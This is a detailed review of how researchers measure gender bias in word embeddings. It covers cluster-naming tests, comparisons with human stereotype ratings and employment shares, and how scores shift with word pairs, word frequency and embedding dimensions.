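The choice of intruder affects how hard the task is. Chang and colleagues chose intruders that were prominent in another group, so that people could not reject a word just because it was rare. Chang and McKeown drew theirs at random from the vocabulary, which could make some of them easy to spot. A random word like "mortgage" would stand out among four unrelated jobs, so the cluster would score highly just for containing jobs.

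The task also exposes words that a program has put in the wrong group. In the 2009 study, one group from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and 87.5% of people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the program had put it in the group.

Researchers still use word intrusion. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people found the intruder 93% to 98% of the time, but they compared short summaries of conversations, which give much more context than single words. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) names the cost of human judges as a main obstacle and adds a test of whether two groups are distinct, in which people try to recognise sets that mix words from both. That test would suit the clusters that Caliskan and colleagues called "Engineering and Automotive" and "Engineering and Electronics", which both contain forms of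 "engineer", "contractor" and "driver".

### Coherent, well named and gendered

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) calls a group of words coherent when people who see the words together can recognise a category. Different people may still give that category different names. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) argues that word intrusion measures coherence, not interpretability, and cites earlier work in which software developers and managers interpreted the same groups of words differently.

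Researchers need a separate test to check whether a name fits its cluster. Chang and McKeown generated names with WordNet, a database that arranges words under broader terms, so that "gown" and "skirt" come under "clothing". Their program chose a meaning for each word in a cluster, collected the broader terms above those meanings, and ranked the terms by their distance from all the words. People then judged whether words from inside and outside the cluster belonged under each name. The baseline name was the word nearest the centre of the cluster.

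| Name tested | Accepted for words in the cluster | Accepted for outside words |
|---|---|---|
| Central word | 60% | 18% |
| Program's first choice | 62% | 16% |
| Program's second choice | 54% | 20% |
| Program's third choice | 65% | 4% |
| Program's fourth choice | 45% | 11% |

The paper's main text reports the third choice as the best name, but the researchers could know this only after the test. The program's first choice barely beats the central word. With three outside words for each of 15 clusters, 4% is 2 words out of 45, and 16% is 7. The third choice's advantage could disappear with new clusters.

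A coherent and well-named cluster may still not be gendered. In the professor reviews, one cluster contains "teacher", "professor", "lecturer", "lady" and "dude". Reviewers used "teacher" more about women and "professor" and "lecturer" more about men, and the cluster has five female-associated words and seven male-associated ones. The words plainly belong together, but the program's first choice of name was "man". Comparing whole clusters would miss the gender difference between job titles within this one.

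A cluster can also lean towards one gender without matching any stereotype. Caliskan and colleagues found a male cluster of numbers, dates and measurements, with entries like "1500", "acres" and "ft". The cluster is coherent and its name fits, but few people would call "acres" a masculine word. To learn whether people see a cluster as gendered, researchers should ask them directly, as they have done for single occupations with stereotype ratings. Chang and McKeown did not ask their judges about gender.

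### Blind naming, held-out words and several values of k

Swinger and colleagues came closest to a blind test. They showed crowd workers three words, such as "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman", and several groups of names, and asked which group society would stereotypically link with the words. The workers didn't see the program's answer. They had about eight groups to choose from on average, and their most common choice matched the program's 65% of the time. The researchers decided against asking whether a given link was a stereotype because people can justify almost any link once they have seen it, even one between the colour red and a group of names. The test covered three ordinary embeddings, so it doesn't confirm the links in the debiased one. Workers had to pass a test on the names before taking part, and only 37% did.

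Outside dictionaries can also keep researchers from choosing names that suit their expectations. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, clustered gender-associated words from online forums and named each cluster with the most common tag that an existing tagger gave its words. But the tagger lacked tags for much of the forums' slang, and the researchers gave each untagged cluster the name of its nearest neighbour. For example, "interracial" formed a cluster by itself and was named "Relationship: Intimate/sexual" because the nearest cluster was "lesbian, bisexual". The researchers also ranked the tags by how many clusters had them, so a tag could rise in the ranking just because a larger $k$ split its words into more clusters.

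Held-out words would show whether a cluster's name fits more than the words that suggested it. A researcher could set aside a fifth of the occupations, cluster and name the rest, and then assign each held-out word to the nearest cluster. If "paediatrician" and "hospice worker" went into a cluster called "care work" but "welder" did not, the result would support the name. Chang and McKeown's naming test did not do this, because the program had already used the cluster's words to choose the name.

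Trying several values of $k$ is the easiest of these checks. In the invented example, "nurse", "midwife" and "nanny" share a cluster at all three values, so their grouping doesn't depend on which one is used. "Receptionist" and "accountant" separate at $k = 4$, and "nurse" and "manager" share a cluster only at $k = 2$. A study could report, for each pair of occupations, how often the two words fall in the same cluster as $k$ goes from 2 to 20. Caliskan and colleagues examined other values but published the clusters only for 11, so readers can't tell whether "nurse" would have stayed with "therapist" at 8 or 15.

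## Checking gender labels against human ratings and employment figures

In most of these experiments, the gender labels came from the embedding itself. Researchers can instead use three outside standards. A stereotype rating records how strongly people think of a job as male or female. An employment share is the percentage of a job's workers who are women or men. Definitional gender is the gender, if any, that the word's meaning specifies.

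### Occupations on which the standards disagree

"Waitress" is female by all three standards. "Nurse" is female by ratings and employment figures but neutral by definition. Ratings and employment figures can also conflict. "Radiologist" is among the fifty most female occupations in the list that Yarrabelly and colleagues drew from crowd ratings, but most radiologists in the United States are men. More American women than men tend bar, yet when Bolukbasi and colleagues showed ten crowd workers the analogy "she is to hostess as he is to bartender", eight called it a gender stereotype, presumably because they think of a bartender as a man.

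Deciding whether a word is gendered by definition also requires judgement, even though it seems the most objective of the three. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention "rabbi", which counts as a male word only if one disregards the Jewish congregations that recognise women as rabbis. Their crowd workers answered two separate questions about each pair, whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a stereotype. All ten accepted "waitress" and "waiter" as a proper pair. For "hairdresser" and "barber", six said it was a proper pair and five said it was a stereotype.

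Turning employment shares into gender labels takes several decisions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "writers and authors" as one group, so *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), a study of language models, had to use one figure for two words that were rated separately. Cut-offs also differ between studies. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), on AI help with student writing, labels a job female if at least 60% of its workers are women, male if at least 60% are men, and neutral otherwise. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), which describes a set of AI-generated images, uses a simple majority. Women were 47.1% of all employed Americans in 2025, so a job with 48% women has a male majority even though women are slightly overrepresented in it.

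### The 2016 crowd ratings

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers in the United States whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Ten workers judged each word, and their answers gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked about stereotypes rather than personal views because they expected more consistent answers and thought people might be more comfortable describing their culture's stereotypes than their own biases.

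The rank correlation between these ratings and the projection scores in the Google News embedding was 0.51. A rank correlation compares the order of two lists, and is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so the two rankings share only about a quarter of their variation. If both scores follow bell curves, they rank the same occupation as more female in about 68% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

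Some of the disagreement must be noise, since ten people are a small panel, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also computed projection scores in a GloVe embedding of web text, and these had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the scores from the news embedding. If 0.81 is the reliability of a projection score, and embeddings would match stereotypes perfectly without noise, the reliability of the ratings would have to be about 0.32 to bring the correlation down to 0.51. The ratings of two panels of ten workers would then correlate at only about 0.32, which is hard to believe for a list that includes "nurse" and "plumber". More probably, the two embeddings share associations that people don't have, or don't think of as stereotypes.

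### Extreme beliefs and jobs in the middle

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, studied which beliefs embeddings reproduce best. They chose 57 identities, or words for kinds of people, such as "nurse", "senator", "mother" and "thug". Fifteen respondents rated each identity on seventeen dimensions: gender, age, five racial or ethnic groups, goodness, strength, activity, and links to seven institutions such as medicine and politics. The gender slider ran from "always male" to "always female". Joseph and Morgan compared the average ratings with twelve public embeddings, then repeated the analysis with three older surveys, including the 2016 crowd study, from which they used the ratings of 287 occupations.

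Embeddings reproduced beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race. They did better on dimensions where the survey ratings of identities varied more (a correlation of 0.91), and this variation explained most of the difference between dimensions. So a list of strongly stereotyped jobs will usually show closer agreement with human ratings than a list of mildly stereotyped ones, even in the same embedding.

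Joseph and Morgan then tested individual beliefs. They compared each occupation with those that people had rated as more male or more female, and counted how often the embedding put the pair in the same order. The embedding agreed with the 2016 ratings in 82.1% of comparisons. This is well above the 68% that a correlation of 0.51 implies, partly because they used whichever combination of embedding, gender words and formula agreed best with each survey. For their own survey, the agreement across all seventeen dimensions was 74.9%.

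The order was almost always right at the extremes, but results varied widely for beliefs near the middle. Joseph and Morgan conclude that embeddings accurately capture the most extreme and most widely shared beliefs. Extreme beliefs are also widely shared because an identity can only average close to "always female" if nearly everyone gives that answer.

Part of this pattern arises because occupations with middling ratings have more words close to them, which makes them harder to rank even if the embedding represents them no worse. If ratings and embedding scores follow bell curves, and the embedding places every occupation with the same amount of random error, an overall accuracy of 82% corresponds to about 77% for an occupation with an average rating and 94% for one that is two standard deviations from the average.

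This finding gives only limited support to clusters built from extreme words. Joseph and Morgan started with beliefs that people hold strongly and found that embeddings match them, whereas Gonen and Goldberg started with words that have extreme projection scores, which people may not agree about. For example, "protege" is one of the most male occupations in the news embedding, but probably few people would name it as a typical man's job. Most of the thousand words that Gonen and Goldberg clustered are not words for people, so a survey of identities provides little evidence about them.

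For occupations that people rate as nearly neutral, a male or female label agrees with the human rating only slightly more often than chance. Assuming the 2016 correlation and normally distributed scores centred on neutral, an occupation that people rate two standard deviations towards female has a female projection score about 89% of the time. For one rated only 0.2 standard deviations towards female, the figure is about 55%, but cluster accuracy gives both words the same weight.

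Joseph and Morgan also tested the hard-debiased embedding. The correlation between people's ratings and the gender direction was 0.05 for the 2016 occupations but 0.4 for their own set of identity words. They warn that an evaluation based only on occupations can make debiasing look more complete than it is. But their set includes "mother", "father", "sister" and "brother", and hard debiasing leaves such words gendered on purpose. A few words with extreme ratings could produce much of the 0.4. The 0.05 is also less certain than it looks, because its reported p-value of 0.84 would fit a sample of about 20 words, not 287.

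### Comparisons with employment

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) compared the Google News embedding with US census figures for 2015. They averaged the vectors for a list of male words and, separately, for a list of female words, then scored each occupation by how much nearer its vector was to one average than to the other. These scores explained 46% of the variation in women's employment shares on a logarithmic scale. Occupations with about equal numbers of women and men had scores near zero. The scores therefore tended to reflect both the direction and the size of the gender imbalance.

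The relationship also held in the past. Garg and colleagues used a separate embedding, built from American books and other texts, for each decade from 1910 to 1990. In each decade, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% female. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards zero as women entered more of the occupations.

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between official British employment figures for 62 occupations and their gender associations in a GloVe embedding. The ten occupations most associated with women in the embedding include "nurse", "housekeeper" and "bartender". Those most associated with men include "secretary", even though most people who do that job are women. The embedding was trained on Wikipedia and newswire, where "secretary" often means a secretary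 of state or the head of a party, while the employment figures count only people in the office job.

Sutton and colleagues then removed the direction between "himself" and "herself", and the correlation with employment fell to 0.178. The correlation was no longer statistically significant, but with 62 occupations the true value could be from about −0.08 to 0.41. The test also uses only each occupation's similarity to gendered words, so it can't show whether "nurse" is still close to "housekeeper".

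*Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to everyday language. It used embeddings trained on conversations, books, films and television, some of it by or for children, and combined the results for 82 occupations. The correlation with US employment shares in 1998 was 0.53. In the speech of children, whose average age was about three, it was 0.46. These are small bodies of text, so the overall correlation is more trustworthy than the result for any single word. Some individual results look like noise. "Sheriff", for instance, is one of the six most female occupations in the children's speech.

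### Stereotypes or staffing

Ratings and employment shares are related, so an embedding that matches one will usually match the other. Garg and colleagues tried to separate them using occupations that had both a census figure and a 2016 crowd rating. The ratings explained 66% of the variation in embedding scores, and the employment shares explained 41%. When the researchers put both into one regression, the ratings still predicted the embedding scores (p < 0.00001), but the employment shares were no longer a significant predictor (p > 0.2). The researchers conclude that the embedding is closer to stereotypes than to actual employment.

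Garg and colleagues found further support for this by predicting each occupation's human rating and embedding score from the share of its workers who are women. The residuals of the two predictions had a correlation of 0.65, so jobs that people rate as more female than their staffing would suggest also tend to have embedding scores that are more female than their staffing would suggest.

The regression result calls for caution. The 66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, much higher than the 0.51 in the 2016 study, which used the same embedding and ratings but a longer list of occupations and a rank correlation. Joseph and Morgan give the correlation in a later version of the paper as 0.65, which would reduce the explained share to 42%. The regression also puts employment at a disadvantage, because Census categories match single words imperfectly and the 2015 figures are later than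 much of the news text. Crowd workers, by contrast, rated the same words that the embedding represents. When two related measures are used to explain a third, the one with less error tends to appear more important even if the other matters as much.

### Word associations

Du, Wu and Lan (2019), in *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test*, measured gender associations without using running text. They started from a large collection of word association tests, in which people see a word and write down the first words that come to mind. After cleaning, it held almost 3.7 million responses from about 84,000 people. Du and colleagues linked two words whenever someone had given one in response to the other, and counted how often this happened. They then let gender spread through the network from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she":

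$$P_{t+1} = \alpha\, T P_t + (1-\alpha)\, P_0$$

Each word has two numbers in $P$, one for male influence and one for female influence. In the starting state, $P_0$, only the ten pairs have nonzero values. At each step, influence spreads between linked words according to the link strengths in the matrix $T$, and the ten pairs receive a little more. The constant $\alpha$, here 0.99, lets the influence spread far. When the numbers stop changing, a word's score is its male influence minus its female influence.

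The table compares these scores with the embedding results. The figures for Garg and colleagues come from the occupations with both a census share and a rating.

| Source of the gender scores | Correlation with employment | Correlation with 2016 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Google News embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues | – | 0.51 |
| Google News embedding, Garg and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia and newswire embedding, Sutton and colleagues | 0.57 | – |
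| Speech, books, film and television embeddings, Charlesworth and colleagues | 0.53 | – |
| Wikipedia embedding, Du and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Word associations, Du and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Word associations match the ratings better than the embedding does, so Du and colleagues infer that the stereotypes in people's minds differ from those in text. One difference is that people connect words through looks and sounds. "Building" leans male in the network because people associate both buildings and men with "tall", a link that an embedding would probably miss.

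The Wikipedia embedding matches employment and ratings equally well, which doesn't fit Garg and colleagues' conclusion that embeddings are closer to stereotypes. However, the two studies used different texts, and Du and colleagues did not use the same occupations for both comparisons. The safer conclusion for now is that embeddings follow both employment and ratings.

Du and colleagues also used their network to check debiasing on more than 11,000 words. Hard debiasing reduced the correlation between word association scores and embedding scores from about 0.36 to about 0.06, while gender-neutral GloVe reduced it only from 0.38 to 0.34. They conclude that neither method removes gender stereotypes entirely, because both remaining correlations are statistically significant. But with so many words almost any correlation is significant, and a correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent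 of the variation. Like the British test, this one uses only similarity to gendered words, so it does not contradict the evidence that gender clusters survive debiasing.

### Gender norms for role names

Psychologists have collected ratings of this kind, often to study how readers work out whether "the surgeon" in a story is a man or a woman. *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns* (Misersky, Gygax and colleagues, 2014) provides ratings in Czech, English, French, German, Italian, Norwegian and Slovak. A 2023 paper with nearly the same title, *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*, adds Chinese, Finnish and Russian. Such studies usually ask people to estimate what share of a group are women or men, a slightly different task from the one the 2016 crowd workers had. Someone can know that most pharmacists are women without thinking of pharmacy as feminine. *Stimulus Selection Based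 on Gender Ratios* (2024) examines whether the estimates reveal stereotyped beliefs about a job or only which gender people assign to it.

People are good at estimating the gender ratios of roles. In *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015) found real ratios for 290 of 422 role names, mostly in British government statistics, and considered 205 of these unproblematic. The perceived and real ratios had similar averages and were highly correlated, with some notable exceptions.

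Grammar complicates the ratings in many languages. Russian has separate words for a male and a female teacher, "uchitel" and "uchitelnitsa", but the masculine form is also used for teachers in general. In *The Interaction of Morphological and Stereotypical Gender Information in Russian*, participants rated 160 role names in the masculine plural, and some took words such as the one for "florists" to mean only men. A low rating for women can therefore reflect the form of the word as much as the job. The wording of the question may also matter. In a 2026 conference paper, *Elicitation Bias Caused by Minority/Majority Focus in Norming Studies of Gender Ratios*, Rosar and Zacharski asked 306 German speakers about 96 activities, such as taking the train. They had some participants estimate the share of women and others the share of men, to test whether the answers matched.

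Researchers still collect new ratings. *Stereotypically thinking*, from December 2024, has people rate Polish and English nouns separately for feminine and masculine traits, so a word can score low on both. But several AI studies from 2025 and 2026 use older ratings or none. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* combines employment figures with ratings from 2003. *Contaminated Collaboration* calls its categories stereotypes but defines them entirely by employment. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) checks its stereotyped professions against labour statistics that four language models looked up. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) takes its list of stereotyped occupations, and the gender linked to each, from the language model GPT-4o.

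Labeling occupations with a language model costs little, and its labels for "nurse" or "plumber" will match people's. But this method repeats a weakness of the 2019 clustering experiment, because the labels again come from a system trained on text. If the model has learned an association that people don't share, a test that uses its labels won't reveal it.

Readers can also mistake computed labels for human ones. In a widely read literature review, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) describe Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour score as the share of stereotypically male or female words near a given word, and say that these words come from "human annotation". But Gonen and Goldberg took them from projection scores in the embedding before debiasing, as they explain in a footnote. Readers who rely on the review may therefore think that people judged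 which words near "nurse" were stereotypically male or female.

### Accurate description or bias

Most nurses are women, so an embedding that places "nurse" towards "she" is in one sense accurate. Some researchers treat such associations mainly as information. Garg and colleagues use them to track social change over a century, which they could not do with a debiased embedding. Social role theory, which *Does Gender-Fair Language Pay Off?* summarises, holds that people form their ideas of an occupation by seeing who works in it, which gives a reason to expect embeddings to match employment. Bolukbasi and colleagues discuss a closely related argument, that the embedding merely reflects society and that we should debias society instead.

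Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that software can widen existing differences. In their example, someone searches a university's website for a doctoral student in computer science, and two students have pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. Because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine could rank John's page higher, making Mary harder to find in a field that already has few women. They accept that the associations could be useful statistics in special cases, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

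The association in this example may be accurate, since most computer scientists are men. But that doesn't establish whether Mary is a computer scientist, and her page already has that information. The harm comes from applying a group's employment share to a person about whom better information is available.

The data also don't fully support the defence that the embeddings are accurate. Employment shares explain only about half of the variation in embedding scores, and Garg and colleagues found that where the scores deviate from employment shares, they tend to do so in the direction of people's stereotypes. Employment shares aren't a neutral baseline either. Charlesworth and colleagues point out that cause may run in both directions, since the way people talk about a job can influence who goes into it.

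Accuracy is therefore a good reason to treat an embedding as a record of society, but a poor reason to use it to judge individuals. It is still unclear whether the clusters follow human ratings or employment figures. The most useful words for finding out are those on which the two disagree, such as "bartender". In the embedding that Sutton and colleagues used, "bartender" leans female, which matches American staffing but goes against the stereotype. A few dozen such words would make a fair test, but no clustering experiment so far has chosen its words this way.

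## How gender scores change with word pairs, word forms and frequency

The gender label an embedding gives an occupation word depends on a score that can change for reasons unrelated to the job. In the Google News embedding, for example, "surgeon" is male by one measure when the comparison words are "she" and "he", but female when they are "woman" and "man".

### Ten word pairs and 320 professions

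Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions separately with each of the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had combined into one gender direction. They tested four measures, but two of these are identical for a single pair, which leaves three scores:

- The projection score here uses a single pair, with all vectors at length 1.
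- The inner-product score, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed, is $\vec{w} \cdot (\vec{x} - \vec{y}) / \lVert \vec{x} - \vec{y} \rVert$ for the pair $x$ and $y$. It keeps the vectors at their original lengths.
- The neighbour score takes the 100 nearest gender-neutral words and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female.

The sign of a score labels the profession male or female. Zhang and colleagues treated each word pair as an annotator and measured how well the ten annotators agreed, using the kappa statistic:

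$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If each word pair labelled half the professions female, any two pairs would agree on 50% of them by chance, and agreement on 75% would give a kappa of 0.5.

Across the ten pairs, kappa was 0.45 for the projection score, 0.42 for the inner-product score and 0.29 for the neighbour score. The first two values count as moderate agreement and the third as fair under a widely used convention. If the labels split evenly, a kappa of 0.45 means that two word pairs give the same label to nearly three-quarters of the professions, and 0.29 means just under two-thirds.

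Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same direction with all ten pairs under the projection and inner-product scores, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbour score. This test is strict because a profession fails if even one pair gives a different direction. If every profession were equally unstable, we would expect only about 16% to have ten matching labels at a kappa of 0.45. The observed share of about a quarter suggests that some professions are much more stable than others, presumably the ones that lean strongly towards one gender.

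Zhang and colleagues also changed the form of the words. The table gives the average kappa for each change.

| Labels compared | Projection | Inner product | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different word pairs | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| A pair and its capitalised form, such as "She" and "He" | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| A profession and its plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| A profession and its capitalised form | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
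| A profession and its form in all capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The projection score based on "she" and "he" labels "surgeon" male and "surgeons" female. People's stereotypes of surgeons are very unlikely to depend on whether the word is plural, so at least one label doesn't reflect them well. The neighbour score is the most consistent across word forms, probably because "surgeon" and "surgeons" share many neighbours. The lowest kappa for any capitalised pair was 0.03, for "gal" and "guy" under the projection score, possibly because "Guy" is also a man's name.

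Changing the word pair also changed the sizes of the scores. Zhang and colleagues counted a change as relevant if it exceeded one standard deviation of the scores of about 48,000 common words. Switching pairs caused a relevant change in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the measure, whereas two unrelated scores drawn from the same bell curve would differ by that much only 48% of the time. These percentages probably exaggerate the instability, because scores may be more widely spread for professions than for common words.

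### Why the sign flips

Each word pair gives its own gender direction. The average cosine between these directions was 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees, compared with 0 for randomly chosen pairs of words. Two directions 60 degrees apart would give a randomly oriented vector the same sign 67% of the time, for a kappa of 0.33. The word pairs' agreement on real professions was only somewhat higher.

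Suppose one gender direction is (1, 0) and another is (0.5, 0.87), with positive scores for female. A profession at (−0.02, 0.05) scores −0.02 on the first and about +0.03 on the second, so its label changes from male to female. A profession at (−0.20, 0.05) scores −0.20 and about −0.06, so it is labeled male on both. Changing the direction is more likely to reverse the sign of a small score than a large one.

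Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that the inner-product score is robust to swapping one word pair for another with roughly the same difference vector, such as "man, woman" for "king, queen". When Zhang and colleagues made this swap, the scores of 91 of the 320 professions changed direction.

They also tested the scores on words with a known gender, such as "lioness" and "rooster". For 26 animal names, the average kappa between the computed and true genders was 0.42 for the projection score but only 0.15 for the neighbour score, which classified "bull" as female when computed with one of the word pairs. Animal names are a hard test for an embedding trained on news, where "bull" often refers to the stock market. Still, the neighbour score's trouble with words like "bull" is a reason to doubt its results for occupation words such as "accountant".

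The researchers also reject the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" as evidence of gender bias. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so replacing one with the other moves the answer only a short way from "computer programmer", and "homemaker" is already fairly close to that term, at 0.50. By the same method, man is to "apple" as woman is to "apples". These similarities explain why the answer resembles "computer programmer", but not why it is "homemaker" rather than another similar word. Names of technical jobs are presumably even closer to "computer programmer", so the step from "man" to "woman" must have helped "homemaker" rank above them.

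### Averaging over many pairs

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) judged gender scores to be more reliable. They trained 32 embeddings for each combination of method and text, changing only the random starting numbers, and found that most words kept similar gender scores. The scores were also acceptably consistent across 23 word pairs, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of an average over several items.

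This is consistent with the results for single pairs, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 23 pairs, it reaches the usual threshold of 0.7 even if scores from different pairs correlate at only 0.09 on average, so an average can be stable even when the pairs often disagree. If the scores correlate at about 0.5, as the angles suggest, an average over ten pairs has a reliability of about 0.91. This is a good reason to use many pairs, as Bolukbasi and colleagues do for their principal component, instead of "she" and "he" alone.

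Adding more word pairs helps only if the pairs are good. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, examined the word lists that researchers use to define gender and other categories, and warned that the lists themselves can be biased. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the work with 178 lists from 18 earlier papers. In the same embeddings, similarity to "unpleasantness" varied widely between published lists of "female" words. The pairing also matters. When the researchers shuffled the gender pairs so that words had different partners, "she" and "his" ended up at the same end of the resulting direction. Mismatched pairs also differ in grammar and meaning, and the principal component can pick up those differences instead of gender.

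Newer models are also sensitive to the choice of pair. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared scores based on "woman" and "man" with scores based on "girl" and "boy" in nine text embedding models, which turn words or passages into vectors for uses such as search. In a model from the company Cohere, "cleaner", "accountant" and "lawyer" leaned female with "girl" and "boy" but male with "woman" and "man". In Meta's Llama 2, all the occupations leaned female, and "construction worker" was among the strongest. No stereotype would produce that result, so the female comparison words were probably closer to occupation words in general, which would mean that a score of zero was not neutral. In such a case, the order of the occupations is safer evidence than whether each one leans female or male.

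### Word frequency and shuffled text

Averaging removes errors that differ from pair to pair, but not an error that most pairs share. In English text, male words are usually more frequent than their female counterparts. The 2021 English Wikipedia, for example, contains "he" 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested whether this difference affects gender scores, using eight female and eight male comparison words. In GloVe, the most frequent words tended to lean male and rarer words tended to lean female. In word2vec, frequent words also leaned male, but rare words didn't lean strongly either way.

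Valentini and colleagues tested whether frequent words lean male because they appear in more male contexts. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia five times and trained new embeddings on each version. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so "nurse" is no more likely to appear near "she" than its frequency alone would imply. Any remaining gender pattern must come from the method. Frequent words still leaned male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times, and GloVe still gave rare words a female lean.

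As an alternative, the researchers propose counting how often a word appears near male and female words:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{female context})}{P(w \mid \text{male context})}$$

If "nurse" makes up two in every thousand words near female terms and one in every thousand near male terms, its score is log 2, or about 0.69, no matter how many more male terms the text contains. This score did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. It misses indirect associations, such as the one between two jobs that both appear near "maternity".

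### How frequency could split a list of jobs

Frequency also changes the distances between words, which matters more for clustering. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2023) measured the similarity of random word pairs from different frequency bands. Frequent words were more similar to one another than to other words, even when the embeddings were trained on shuffled text. The result held for word2vec, GloVe and FastText, for cosine and Euclidean distance, and for all 78 combinations of training settings.

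In word2vec, for example, training moves a word's vector each time the word occurs. In shuffled text, frequent words all have nearly the same mix of neighbours, so their vectors end up similar. A rare word has a small, noisy sample of neighbours, and its vector moves less from its random starting point.

If the vectors in a list differ most by word frequency, k-means may put common jobs, such as "teacher" and "manager", in one cluster and rare ones, such as "milliner" and "farrier", in the other. If 70% of the male-labelled jobs are common and 70% of the female-labelled jobs are rare, a split by frequency alone would have a cluster accuracy of 70%.

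Selecting extreme words from GloVe could itself create this imbalance, because frequency shifts common words towards the male end and rare words towards the female end. Frequency would then influence both the labels and the clusters, though it is unclear how much this matters in practice. Valentini and colleagues found that the two largest components of word2vec vectors also followed frequency closely in ordinary Wikipedia text, but they sampled equal numbers of words from every frequency band, and most lists of occupations cover a narrower range.

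The researchers also removed sentences containing "he" until the word was rare, leaving the frequency of "she" almost unchanged. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" could then look more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look male. The researchers suggest choosing male and female comparison words of similar frequency, or repeating documents before training to balance the counts.

### Direct bias and the number of dimensions

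Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, found that direct bias shrinks as an embedding's number of dimensions grows, even when the training text stays the same. The change was often larger than the difference between bodies of text, and Twitter and Wikipedia could swap places in a ranking by direct bias. The direct bias of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to argue that an embedding was biased therefore depends partly on that embedding having 300 dimensions.

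Geometry explains much of the effect. In a space with $d$ dimensions, randomly scattered vectors have an average absolute cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

with any fixed direction. This is 0.16 for 25 dimensions and 0.08 for 100, so in 100 dimensions vectors with no gender association at all would match the 2016 figure. Adding dimensions lowers the score without making the embedding any fairer, as Mirzaev and colleagues point out.

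The order of the professions was much more stable, at least from about 128 dimensions upwards. Labels that depend on this order should therefore also be fairly stable, but direct bias can be compared only between embeddings of the same size. Even then, the choice of words adds uncertainty. When Mirzaev and colleagues resampled the gendered and neutral words, the difference between embeddings from two Reddit forums, on politics and on pictures, was not statistically significant.

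### Formal requirements for a bias score

Schröder and colleagues require a score for the amount of bias in an embedding to be comparable and trustworthy. A score is comparable if its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on which gendered words define the measure. It is trustworthy if it indicates no bias only when every neutral word is equally similar to the male and female words.

| Score | Comparable | Trustworthy |
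|---|---|---|
| Difference in similarity for one word | No | Yes |
| WEAT effect size | Yes | No |
| Direct bias | Yes | No |
| SAME | Yes | Yes |

The WEAT effect size can miss the gender leanings of individual words because it compares the averages of two groups. If each group has one word that leans 0.1 towards male and one that leans 0.1 towards female, the averages are equal and the effect size is zero. The effect size can also make tiny leanings look large because it divides the difference between the averages by the spread of the scores. If every word in one group scores +0.001 and every word in the other scores −0.001, the effect size is 2, the maximum, just as it would be with scores of +0.1 and −0.1.

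Direct bias fails because a principal component can miss what the gender pairs have in common. Suppose two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both point one unit to the right, so their average is horizontal. But they vary most vertically, so the principal component is vertical. A word whose vector points directly to the right would then count as neutral.

The researchers' own score, SAME, works like direct bias but replaces the principal component with the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector. To test it, they trained 330 versions of the language model BERT on sentences in which each occupation had a chosen probability of appearing with "he" or "she". SAME explained about 40% of the variation in these probabilities on average, compared with about 10% for direct bias. The ordinary difference in similarity to male and female words did exactly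 as well as SAME, because within one model it differs from SAME only by a constant factor. SAME does make different embeddings easier to compare.

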